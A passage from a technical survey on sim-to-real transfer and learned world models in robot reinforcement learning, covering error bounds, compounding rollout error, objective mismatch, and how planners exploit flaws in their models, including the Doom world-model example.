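Because of this limitation, the method's guarantee holds only if the best policy for the robot earns a similar return in the simulator. If its two returns differ by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, the learned policy's return on the robot is at most $4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ below the best policy's, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and all returns include a bonus for varied actions. The bound is loose, since it allows a loss of 40 per cent of $R_{\max}$ when $\epsilon = 0.02$.

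Every transition that can happen on the robot must also be possible in the simulator. A simulator with a fixed coefficient of 0.5 and no randomness never produces the real block's 1.25 m slide, so the classifiers could separate the two tables perfectly and the penalty would have no limit. *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (Eysenbach, 2020) identifies this need for randomness as the main limitation and suggests adding noise or combining several simulators.

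In tests on pairs of simulated environments, the target robot had a disabled joint or faced an obstacle that was missing from the practice environment. DARC matched or exceeded reinforcement learning trained directly on the target in three of four tasks, and used 5 to 10 times less experience in the target environment. In another test, the practice environment ended an attempt whenever a simulated humanoid began to fall, but the target environment did not. The policy trained with DARC stayed upright for nearly the whole attempt, while the alternatives fell almost at once.

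Later methods have used their own test environments, which makes their results hard to compare. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu et al., 2024) provides a common benchmark in which friction or gravity changes to between 0.1 and 5 times its original value, joints lose part of their range, limbs change size, or mazes change layout. No method did best across all the changes. The benchmark runs entirely in simulation, so it tests whether a method can handle a known change in dynamics, but not whether it can handle the mixture of errors on a physical robot.

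### Learning on the robot without forgetting

If the robot can practise safely, the engineer can continue training the policy on the hardware. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* tests this in more than 100 training runs on three physical robots. A Franka arm lifted a cube using small greyscale images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 followed speed commands, and a remote-controlled car parked at a target. All three started with policies that solved the task in simulation but did worse on the hardware. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking place.

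Naive further training can destroy the skill the policy already has, because the critic's overestimates and the policy's updates can reinforce each other. To see how to interrupt this cycle, suppose the critic makes $M$ updates before each update of the policy. Let $e$ be the critic's error, measured as the distance of its parameters from the values that would suit the current policy and data, and suppose that each critic update multiplies this error by at most $q < 1$. If $\theta$ is the policy's parameters after its update, and $\theta^{\text{eq}}$ is where an accurate critic would have moved them, then approximately

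$$\|\theta - \theta^{\text{eq}}\| \;\le\; \beta\, c\, q^{M}\, \|e\|,$$

where $\beta$ is the policy's learning rate and $c$ is how strongly its update depends on the critic. The critic needs to adapt faster than the policy changes. With $q = 0.9$, a single critic update leaves 90 per cent of the error, but 20 updates leave only 12 per cent. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the remaining harm, though it also slows useful changes. The formula is a local approximation and fails if critic updates do not reduce the error, for example because the critic overfits a small dataset.

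The researchers tested this remedy along with two ways to make the data change less abruptly. One is to mix old data with new, starting with half of each and then reducing the old data's share to zero. The other is a *warm start*, in which the robot collects data with the unchanged simulator policy before learning begins. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

| Training choice | Franka arm | Go1 | Race car |
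|---|---|---|---|
| Length of warm start | 20 attempts, 5,000 transitions | 5 attempts, 5,000 transitions | 5 attempts, 1,250 transitions |
| No warm start | Still learned well | Clear drop in performance | Clear drop in performance |
| Policy updates at every critic step, same learning rate | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| One policy update per 20 critic updates, lower learning rate | Improved | Improved | Improved |
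| Reuse of data from earlier real runs | Better performance | Better performance | Better performance |

The tests in the third row included a warm start, so extra data alone didn't prevent the cycle. The successful version changed both the update frequency and the learning rate, so we can't tell from these runs how much each contributed. In simulated transfers with deliberately wrong physics, stability improved as $M$ increased from 1 to 20 and the learning rate decreased. Retaining the simulator's own data also helped, even though it came from the wrong dynamics, because it kept the critic from changing too suddenly. This data had to be removed from the mixture after five attempts so that the final policy would fit the real robot.

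With the full method, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets. The car parked faster and more accurately after 20 attempts of roughly four seconds each. People still had to reset and supervise the robots. The method therefore depends on early hardware failures being acceptable, even though engineers turned to simulators to avoid such failures.

### Why walking transfers more easily than grasping

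The Go1 needed this extra training partly because the researchers deliberately made its task harder by training it on only a third of the usual range of forward-speed commands. A policy trained on the full range with 8,192 randomised simulators in parallel transferred well without further learning. A policy trained with 128 simulators scored about as well in simulation, but on the robot it was less stable and earned much lower rewards. The smaller sample of simulators probably worsened simulation optimisation bias.

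In contrast, the arm's initial policy often failed to grasp the cube despite randomised lighting, colours and camera positions. The study attributes the failures mainly to contact between the gripper and the cube and to differences between simulated and real images. It describes simulators as generally more accurate for locomotion than for tasks with complicated contact or visual scenes.

The arm's task depended on both contact and images, so its result doesn't show which caused more trouble. The pushing experiment by Iannotta and colleagues helps separate the two, because a separate tracking system gave the policy the box's position. Without an estimate of the dynamics, the success rate fell from 93 per cent in simulation to 69 per cent on the robot, even with the centre of mass fixed. Errors in contact physics and tracking can therefore cause a large performance gap even when the way the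 policy interprets images doesn't change.

Contact alone cannot explain the difference, because walking also depends on contact. A likely reason is that a walking robot can correct a small slip with its next step and is rewarded for keeping roughly the commanded speed, whereas a small slip during a grasp may drop the cube and end the attempt. The race car fits this explanation. An error in tyre friction was enough to make it miss a precise target, even though it received its full position and speed and had no object to handle.

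### When the policy should explore or stop

Direct transfer can fail so completely that the robot never succeeds at the task and has little to learn from. In that case, exploration policies trained in a simulator may still be useful. For example, an arm that cannot slide a block so that it stops on a mark can still hit the block at various speeds, and the robot can learn from the resulting slides how the real table behaves.

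*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* tested this with a Franka arm pushing a puck. The robot learned the task in all six trials with exploration policies, while direct transfer failed in all six of its trials. The paper also proves that, for decision processes with a particular low-dimensional structure, the amount of real data needed can grow polynomially with exploration policies, while direct transfer or simple random exploration can require exponentially more. The proof assumes that the simulator's transition probabilities are within a fixed distance of the real ones, and that policies in the simulator can reach every relevant kind of situation. For example, if the simulated arm cannot touch the block, it will not learn to explore by hitting it.

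Where real-world practice is too risky, a policy might instead stop when the dynamics look unfamiliar, as in *Learning When to Stop*. In the worst case, the expert that the policy imitates visits entirely different states in the training environment and the new one. Even unlimited training demonstrations then cannot reveal the right actions in the new environment, so some form of stopping is unavoidable.

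The method needs only a few comparison policies to decide when to halt because of a symmetry. Among 20 policies drawn at random from the same distribution, any particular one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being strictly the first to disagree, so the other 19 will usually trigger a stop in time. An argument from game theory extends this to the unknown expert when the method chooses the set of policies at random from a suitable distribution.

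An engineer could demonstrate the arm's task in the simulator, recording the motor commands, and then on the real table, recording only the positions. The robot would halt if the block reached a position where the candidate policies output different actions. This could work for slow pushing, where the arm can stop while it still controls the block. It would not prevent a bad launch, because the block looks the same on the simulated and real tables until the arm has let go.

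## How a learned dynamics model goes wrong over a planning horizon

An engineer who can't write accurate equations for the table can instead fit a *learned dynamics model*, which many papers call a world model, to recordings of the real arm. The engineer doesn't have to guess the friction coefficient, because the recordings reflect the real friction. But the model's accuracy depends on which pushes the engineer recorded.

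A simple test is to run a policy chosen in advance and compare its return in the model with its return on the real arm. The gap then reflects only the model's own errors. It would usually be larger if a planner had used the model to choose the policy, as it is for policies trained in a simulator.

### Fitting the model and using it

Each data point is a transition, which consists of a state $s$, a command $a$, and the state $s'$ a tenth of a second later. If there are only a few states, the engineer can estimate the probability of $s'$ by counting how many times it followed $s$ and $a$, then dividing by the number of times the arm executed command $a$ in state $s$. If the arm never executed $a$ in $s$, this estimate is undefined. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one convention for this case, which is to treat every next state as equally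 likely.

Positions and speeds are continuous, so engineers usually fit a neural network $M_\theta$ by minimising its average squared error,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim \text{data}}\left[\|s' - M_\theta(s,a)\|^2\right].$$

Alternatively, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each quantity and is trained to maximise the probability it assigns to the recorded next states. In both cases, the training objective is averaged only over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy $\pi_D$ visited.

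A planner uses the model to predict the total reward of many command sequences. The arm carries out the first command of the best sequence, and the planner starts again from the new state. The model can also supply synthetic experience for training the policy, with the learning algorithm treating predicted transitions as if the arm had produced them. Sutton's Dyna algorithm did this in 1990 with one-step predictions. Longer predictions require a *rollout*, in which each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction.

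A simulator with too high a friction coefficient makes every slide too short, but it still keeps the block on top of the table. A learned model has no rule that keeps the block there unless the recordings imply one. It may predict gentle pushes to the millimetre and be badly wrong about hard ones. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast model-based reinforcement learning with classical system identification, in which engineers design the recorded movements to cover the whole range of states and actions. The data in model-based reinforcement learning often cluster along paths towards the goal.

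### Errors inside and outside the data

Suppose the engineer records launches at speeds spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s on the real table, where the friction coefficient is 0.4, and fits a straight line to the sliding distances. The true distance grows with the square of the speed, so even within the recorded range the line has a *fitting error* of up to about 2 cm. At 2.8 m/s, outside that range, the line predicts a slide of 60 cm but the block travels 1 m, an *extrapolation error* of 40 cm.

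More launches in the same range would not reduce the 40 cm error. A quadratic curve would remove both errors, but the engineer would need a reason to trust it at 2.8 m/s, since many curves that agree up to 1.5 m/s diverge at higher speeds. Testing the model on held-out recordings of gentle launches measures only the fitting error.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, give a bound with a separate term for each source. It uses *total variation distance*, the share of probability on which two distributions disagree. If the block slips 10 per cent of the time on the real table and 11 per cent of the time in the model, the distance is 1 per cent. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average error in this sense on the states that $\pi_D$ visits, at whichever time step it is worst. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest distance in any state between the action probabilities of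 $\pi_D$ and those of the new policy $\pi$. If $\hat J(\pi)$ is the predicted return and no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, then

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The distance between the old and new policies counts twice because the proof compares their returns twice. It first compares the new policy's return in the model with the old policy's return on the real arm, and then the old policy's return on the arm with the new policy's return there.

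With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 20. If $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_\pi$ are both 0.1 per cent, the model's error adds 0.76 to the permitted gap and the change of policy adds 1.6. If both are 1 per cent, the permitted gap is 23.6, which exceeds the largest possible return, so the bound is useless. Replacing gentle pushes with hard ones makes $\epsilon_\pi$ equal to 1, and the bound is then useless however much data the engineer has.

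The theorem is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how well the model generalises. Janner and colleagues therefore measured generalisation by training models on one policy's data, continuing to improve the policy, and testing the models on the later policies without retraining. The error grew as the policy moved away from the old one, but more slowly for models trained on more data. So more data from the old policy can also improve predictions for similar policies, though this gives little assurance about very different ones.

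### The simulation lemma

If the model's error is small in every state and for every action, the distance between the policies no longer matters. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original result of this kind, the *simulation lemma*, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The lemma guarantees that a policy's predicted return is close to its real return if every transition probability and average reward in the model is close enough to the true value.

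The proof sets aside trajectories that contain a very unlikely transition, because a small absolute error can double the probability of such a transition. Together, these trajectories contribute little to the return. On all other trajectories, the error at each step changes the trajectory's probability by at most a small percentage, and the proof bounds the product of these changes over the horizon.

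Kearns and Singh also worked out how much data this accuracy requires. Their algorithm treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. In their analysis, the required number of visits grows as the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the return, so halving the permitted error requires sixteen times as many visits. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's predictions for states with fewer visits.

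In its usual modern form, the lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's total variation error is at most $\delta$ everywhere. If the model has the correct rewards, then

$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon enters squared for the same reason as $T^2$ in the imitation bound. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with

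$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

The proof tracks how much the real and predicted state distributions overlap. The distributions start identical, and each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the remaining overlap, so after $t$ steps they still share at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of their probability. The return can differ only on the part they don't share, by at most 1 per step. Discounting and summing these differences gives the formula. The classic bound instead adds $\delta$ at every step, so with a 1 per cent error per step it allows the distributions to disagree on 200 per cent of their probability after 200 steps, which is impossible.

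| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Model error per step | Tight bound | Classic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1% | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10% | 90.8 | 990 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that is 99 per cent right at every step can misjudge a policy by about half the possible return. This bound cannot be improved under these assumptions, because the following example reaches it. Suppose the real robot arm never drops the block and earns 1 on every step, for a return of 100. In the model, the block has a 1 per cent chance of slipping on each step, and the arm never recovers it and earns nothing more. The predicted return is then about 50.3.

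Errors in predicted rewards do much less harm. If the model has the right dynamics but mispredicts every reward by 0.01, its predicted return is wrong by at most 1 out of 100. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) similarly finds that, over a fixed horizon, the error in the return can grow quadratically with the number of steps if the transitions are wrong, but only linearly if the rewards are.

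The worst case requires that the arm never recovers the block. In the earlier toy problem, suppose the model gives gentle pushes a slip rate of 11 per cent instead of 10, and a recovery rate of 49 per cent instead of 50. Both errors lower the predicted return, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is still 82.0, close to the true return of 83.6.

An exact formula shows why the gap is so small. Jamieson, in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, states the lemma as an identity. Averaged over starting states, and with the rewards known, it becomes

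$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{\hat{\mathcal M}}(s,a) \sum_{s'}\left[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\right]V^\pi(s'),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal M}$ is the model. An error matters only if the policy reaches that state and action in the model, and only if it shifts probability between next states with different values. A loose block is worth only slightly less than one in contact if the arm can recover it within a few steps.

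### When repeated prediction amplifies an error

Total variation is too strict for continuous motion. If the model predicts that the block will stop after 12.7 cm but it always stops after 12.8 cm, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted a metre. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is 1 mm.

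Whether a millimetre matters depends on what the next steps do to it. The *Lipschitz constant* $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the action is the same. Let the model's error on a single step be at most $\Delta$, and let $e_n$ be the distance between the predicted and real states after $n$ steps. The next step stretches the existing error by at most $K$ and adds at most $\Delta$, so $e_{n+1} \le K e_n + \Delta$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, this gives

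$$e_n \;\le\; \Delta\left(1 + K + K^2 + \cdots + K^{n-1}\right).$$

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for a deterministic model, with $K$ taken from the real dynamics. Asadi and colleagues extend the bound to random transitions and show that $K$ can be the constant of the model or of the real dynamics, whichever is smaller.

With a one-step error of 1 mm and $K = 1$, the bound after 50 steps is 5 cm. With $K = 1.1$, it is about 1.16 m. With $K = 0.9$, it stays below 1 cm however long the rollout lasts. Dynamics with $K$ below 1 are a *contraction*, which means they bring nearby states closer together, so old errors gradually shrink. A block that slides into a corner and stops there behaves roughly like this, because slightly different pushes end in the same place. With a pole balanced on its end, small differences in tilt grow as the pole falls.

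Asadi and colleagues carry the bound over to the value function. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, and $\gamma K < 1$, the predicted value is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}.$$

Suppose the reward falls by 0.1 for every 10 cm between the block and the mark, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An error of 1 mm per step can change the value by up to 9.9 if $K = 1$, but only by up to 0.9 if $K = 0.9$. The limit is lower in the second case because contraction ($K < 1$) replaces one of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a much smaller number.

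The bound on $e_n$ assumes a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a policy reacts to each state. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a value bound of the same form, but with a contraction factor for the policy and model acting together. A policy that steers the block back towards its path can therefore keep rollout errors small even when the block alone would drift, though a policy that overcorrects can make them larger.

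*SmallWorlds* (2025) compares world models in isolated simulated tasks. One model, MoSim, was fairly accurate over short rollouts, but its error grew exponentially as the rollouts got longer. The other three models' errors grew less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell later in the rollout, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

All of these bounds require $\Delta$ to hold everywhere the rollout goes, including unrecorded positions, where the one-step error may be much larger than in training.

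### Why the most accurate model may not be the most useful

Suppose two models are exact except for one slip rate each. Model A gives hard pushes a slip rate of 90 per cent instead of 50. Model B gives gentle pushes a slip rate of 15 per cent instead of 10. The engineer tests both on recordings with the block in contact, half of them gentle pushes and half hard. B does much better on this test, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points compared with 20 for A. But for the policy that only pushes gently, A predicts the return exactly, while B predicts 15.7 instead of 16.9 (with $\gamma = 0.95$).

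Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch*. Models are trained to predict the recorded transitions, but the engineer wants high returns, and better predictions don't always lead to higher returns. They tested this connection with 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated two-legged runner, using each model in a planner that controlled the corresponding system. Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn higher returns. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole state space.

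A search then changed only the last layer of one cart-pole model, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the controller's return without lowering the likelihood of held-out data. The return fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for bad controllers, so this result shows only that a good likelihood score doesn't rule out a bad controller. Such errors are also more damaging here than they would be for a fixed policy, because the planner used the model to choose its actions.

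One partial remedy is to give more weight in training to transitions near the best path. This helped in the cart-pole task when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Training only on points very close to that path made control worse, because the model predicted poorly after small deviations.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) extends the idea from physical dynamics to simulated people who help train robots. Researchers usually judge these simulated people by how closely they resemble real ones, which doesn't measure how much a robot learns from them.

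### Measured errors in recent models

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured rollout error for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, in simulation. They trained versions of a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, to predict from its own predictions. The versions differed in the length of these training rollouts. One method stopped a rollout when the network's five prediction heads disagreed too much. Errors are scaled so that always predicting the average state would score about 1.

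| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| RWM-U, an earlier method | 0.321 | 0.419 |
| Until the prediction heads disagree | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps and the least accurate over 160, so an engineer who tested only short predictions would have chosen the worst model for long ones. In every row, the error grew by less than 70 per cent when the rollout became five times as long, which is far from exponential growth. But the test recordings came from the same collection as the training data, so little can be inferred from these results about extrapolation to a new policy.

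Long rollouts contain ordinary one-step errors as well as compounding error. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of quadrotor models, separates the two by dividing the rollout error by the error of the same model when it receives the real state at every step. A ratio above 1 indicates that feeding predictions back into the model added error. The ratio was lower for a model that predicts in a learned, compressed description of the state than for the baseline. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such improvements and concludes that none eliminates compounding error.

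Video models predict future camera images instead of positions and speeds, and a rollout can look convincing but show the wrong outcome. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore judges a video model mainly by whether policies' success rates in its rollouts agree with their real success rates and rank the policies in the same order. *PiL-World* (2026) also measures how far a rollout gets before a human judge notices an obvious hallucination, such as an object that appears from nowhere.

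In *DreamTrue* (2026), video models predicted the results of 240 action sequences from four policies on simulated two-armed tasks. The baseline model's predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and the improved model's by 7.1. The baseline often showed grasps succeeding when they had actually failed. A line fitted to its results suggests that it overestimates weak policies more than strong ones, predicting a success rate of about 18 per cent for a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and 91 per cent for one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A likely cause is that robot recordings often consist mostly of successful demonstrations and contain few dropped objects.

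*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) models failures explicitly and reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each with 90 recorded attempts. Its model received the first image and the whole sequence of actions from each real attempt, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. This is an easier test than running the policy inside the model, because the policy never has to react to a wrong image. The recorded actions can also reveal the result, since an arm that goes back for a second grasp has probably missed the first time.

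*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) ran three policies inside two video models, and both made the tasks look easier than they were on the real robot. With only five real attempts per policy and task, the size of this bias is uncertain. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), whose rollouts last up to 40 seconds, pretrained models instead tended to underestimate the policies. An engineer therefore can't correct a video model's success rates by subtracting a standard amount, and first has to check on the real robot whether they are too high or too low.

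## Why planners find the errors in their models

A learned model may predict too high or too low a return for a policy or action sequence. A planner compares many of these and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, so it is more likely than an engineer who picks a policy before testing it to end up with one whose predicted return is too high.

### Choosing the highest prediction

Suppose a planner compares the gentle-push policy with several hard-push policies. The recordings contain many gentle pushes, so the model correctly predicts a return of 16.9 for the gentle policy. Each hard-push policy has a true return of 10.5, but the recordings contain few hard pushes. The model's prediction for each hard-push policy is equally likely to be 8 too high, correct, or 8 too low, and the errors are independent. The errors average zero, but the planner chooses a hard-push policy whenever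 the model overrates at least one.

| Hard-push policies compared | Chance of choosing a hard push | Average predicted return of the choice | Average real return of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17.4 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 87% | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 18.5 | 10.5 |

A more thorough search raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. The model's underestimates don't offset its overestimates, because the planner doesn't choose the policies that the model underrates. The result also depends on the errors differing between policies. If the model overrated every policy by the same amount, the planner would still choose correctly.

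This is the same selection effect as simulation optimisation bias, but a learned model tends to be worst where recordings are scarce. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model may greatly underestimate the cost of a region that the data rarely cover, and the planner then favours policies that go there. In their example, a helicopter model is fitted to flights near a desired path, and the new controller leaves that path and enters states where the model is poor.

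### When a model reverses the ranking

*Model exploitation* means preferring a policy because the model misjudges it, when the true environment ranks it lower. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's real return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model. For a given task and set of policies, the model is *exploitable* if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

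$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Only the order matters. A model that halves every return is very inaccurate but not exploitable.

The main theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the set of policies contains an open set and that the real returns are non-trivial. Under these assumptions, every non-trivial model that is not equivalent to the real dynamics is exploitable.

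A model is *trivial* if it predicts the same return for every policy in the set. This would happen if it gave hard and gentle pushes the same slip rate. A model is *equivalent* to the real dynamics if it ranks all the policies in the same order, including ties. For example, a model that gives gentle pushes a slip rate of 15 per cent instead of 10 predicts the wrong return for nearly every policy. But the more often a policy pushes hard on a block in contact, the lower its return, both in the model and on the real table, so the model still ranks the policies correctly.

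An *open set* of policies contains every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from those of any member. In the toy problem, a policy consists of the probability of a hard push when the block is in contact and the probability when it is loose. The possible policies form a square, and any small disc inside the square, excluding the disc's edge, is an open set. A list of ten fixed policies contains no open set.

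The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, the model misranks the two policies reached by a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction. To rule this out throughout an open set of policies, the two returns must increase fastest in the same direction at every policy in the set where both directions are defined. Returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends from the open set to all policies, which makes the model equivalent.

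The definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an incorrect reward function reverses the ranking of two policies. The paper constructs, for every pair of policies whose ranking a wrong model reverses, a reward function that reverses the same ranking under the real dynamics. The opposite construction is sometimes impossible. If one policy always takes an action that earns 1 and another always takes an action that earns 0, an error in the reward can reverse their ranking but an error in the dynamics can't.

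### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem guarantees only that a reversed pair exists, and the two policies' real returns may differ very little. Suppose the model's only error is in how often the arm recovers a loose block. On the real table the arm succeeds half the time with either kind of push, but the model gives hard pushes a 51 per cent chance. One policy always pushes gently. Another pushes hard one time in a thousand when the block is in contact, and always when it is loose. The first has a real return of 16.935 and the second 16.925, but the model predicts 16.935 and 16.971.

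The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order, although their real returns differ by about 0.01. The best policy according to the model is to push gently in contact and hard when the block is loose. This policy also earns the highest possible return on the real table, 16.935. So a planner that optimises perfectly in an exploitable model may still find a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

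The theorem holds even among policies whose returns are close to the best, so discarding bad policies first doesn't prevent reversals. However, if every remaining policy's real return is within 0.1 of the best, choosing the wrong one lowers the real return by at most 0.1.

It is also unclear how well the theorem applies to neural networks. A network with far fewer parameters than there are states cannot adjust its action probabilities independently in every state, so the policies it can represent usually contain no open set. This doesn't make the network safe, because the paper's illustrations use policies with a single adjustable number, and two of the four models still reverse the order of some of them.

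### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Because tiny reversals rarely matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if one policy's real return is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than another's, but its predicted return is more than $\varepsilon$ lower. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest total variation error for any state and action. Then the model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

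$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The formula comes from the tight version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the gap between any single policy's predicted and real returns. Suppose one policy's real return is higher than another's by more than $\varepsilon$, but its predicted return is lower by more than $\varepsilon$. The model's errors on the two policies then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them exceeds $\varepsilon$. $H$ is the horizon at which the lemma's bound equals $\varepsilon$.

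With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, which is 1.1 seconds for an arm that receives ten commands a second. An error of 0.0001 allows 101 steps, or about ten seconds. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore makes the horizon about nine times as long.

A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the largest possible return grows too. A tolerance of 1 is about 9 per cent of that return at a horizon of 11, but only 1 per cent at a horizon of 101. If the engineer accepts reversals of up to 10 per cent of the largest possible return, the same lemma gives a safe horizon of $1 + 1/(9\delta)$, which grows much faster as the model improves than it does with a fixed tolerance.

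| Largest error per step | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

Any longer horizon is unsafe for some tasks. Suppose the arm can push the block from the left or from the right and earns 1 for every step in contact. On the real table, pushing from the left never loses the block, while pushing from the right has a 1 per cent chance at each step of losing it for good. The model has the two sides reversed, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the planner chooses to push from the right, expecting a return of 100, and gets about 50.3 on average.

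Most wrong models do less harm than the formula allows. In two of the paper's three-state examples, the largest possible return is 10 and the formula allows reversals of more than 8. The model in one example had a largest error of 0.81 and reversed policies by at most 0.66. The model in the other had a smaller largest error, 0.64, but reversed them by up to 4.35. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to whether a model ranks policies correctly.

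The formula is also hard to use on a robot. An engineer can't measure the largest error over all states and actions if the recordings leave some out. For continuous motion, a harmless error of a millimetre can make the total variation error 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only two steps.

### An agent that trained inside its own model of Doom

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

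One network compressed each game image into a short code. A second network, trained on recordings of random play, predicted the next code and whether the player would die. Together they formed a substitute for the game, and an evolutionary algorithm trained a small controller entirely inside it. The researchers then tested the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the modelled monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller's movements could make it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller received the second network's internal memory as an input, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

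To make the errors harder to exploit, they raised the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The table gives average scores.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game. An engineer who judged controllers only by their scores inside the model would have chosen the one trained at a temperature of 0.10, which did worst in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller trained in it solved the task.

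At a temperature of 0.10, the controller gets a low real score because the model it trains in contains no danger to learn from. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, the monsters at that setting never shoot, whatever the agent does. Almost every policy then gets a nearly perfect score in the model, so the controller has no reason to learn to dodge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story as one of an agent exploiting a flaw to win, but clever exploitation does not explain the low real score at this setting.

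However, setting the temperature too high makes the model too difficult to learn in, and the researchers could find the best setting only by testing controllers in the real game.

### Collecting data where the new policy goes

The Doom model learned from random play, which may never have reached the situations a skilled player creates. The most direct remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment and add the results to the training data.

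Ross and Bagnell's analysis shows what this achieves. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the planner chooses and $\pi'$ any other policy. For each policy, let $c$ be the largest ratio between how often it visits a state and action and how often that pair occurs in the training data. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error on the training data, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real probabilities. If the planner optimises perfectly and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

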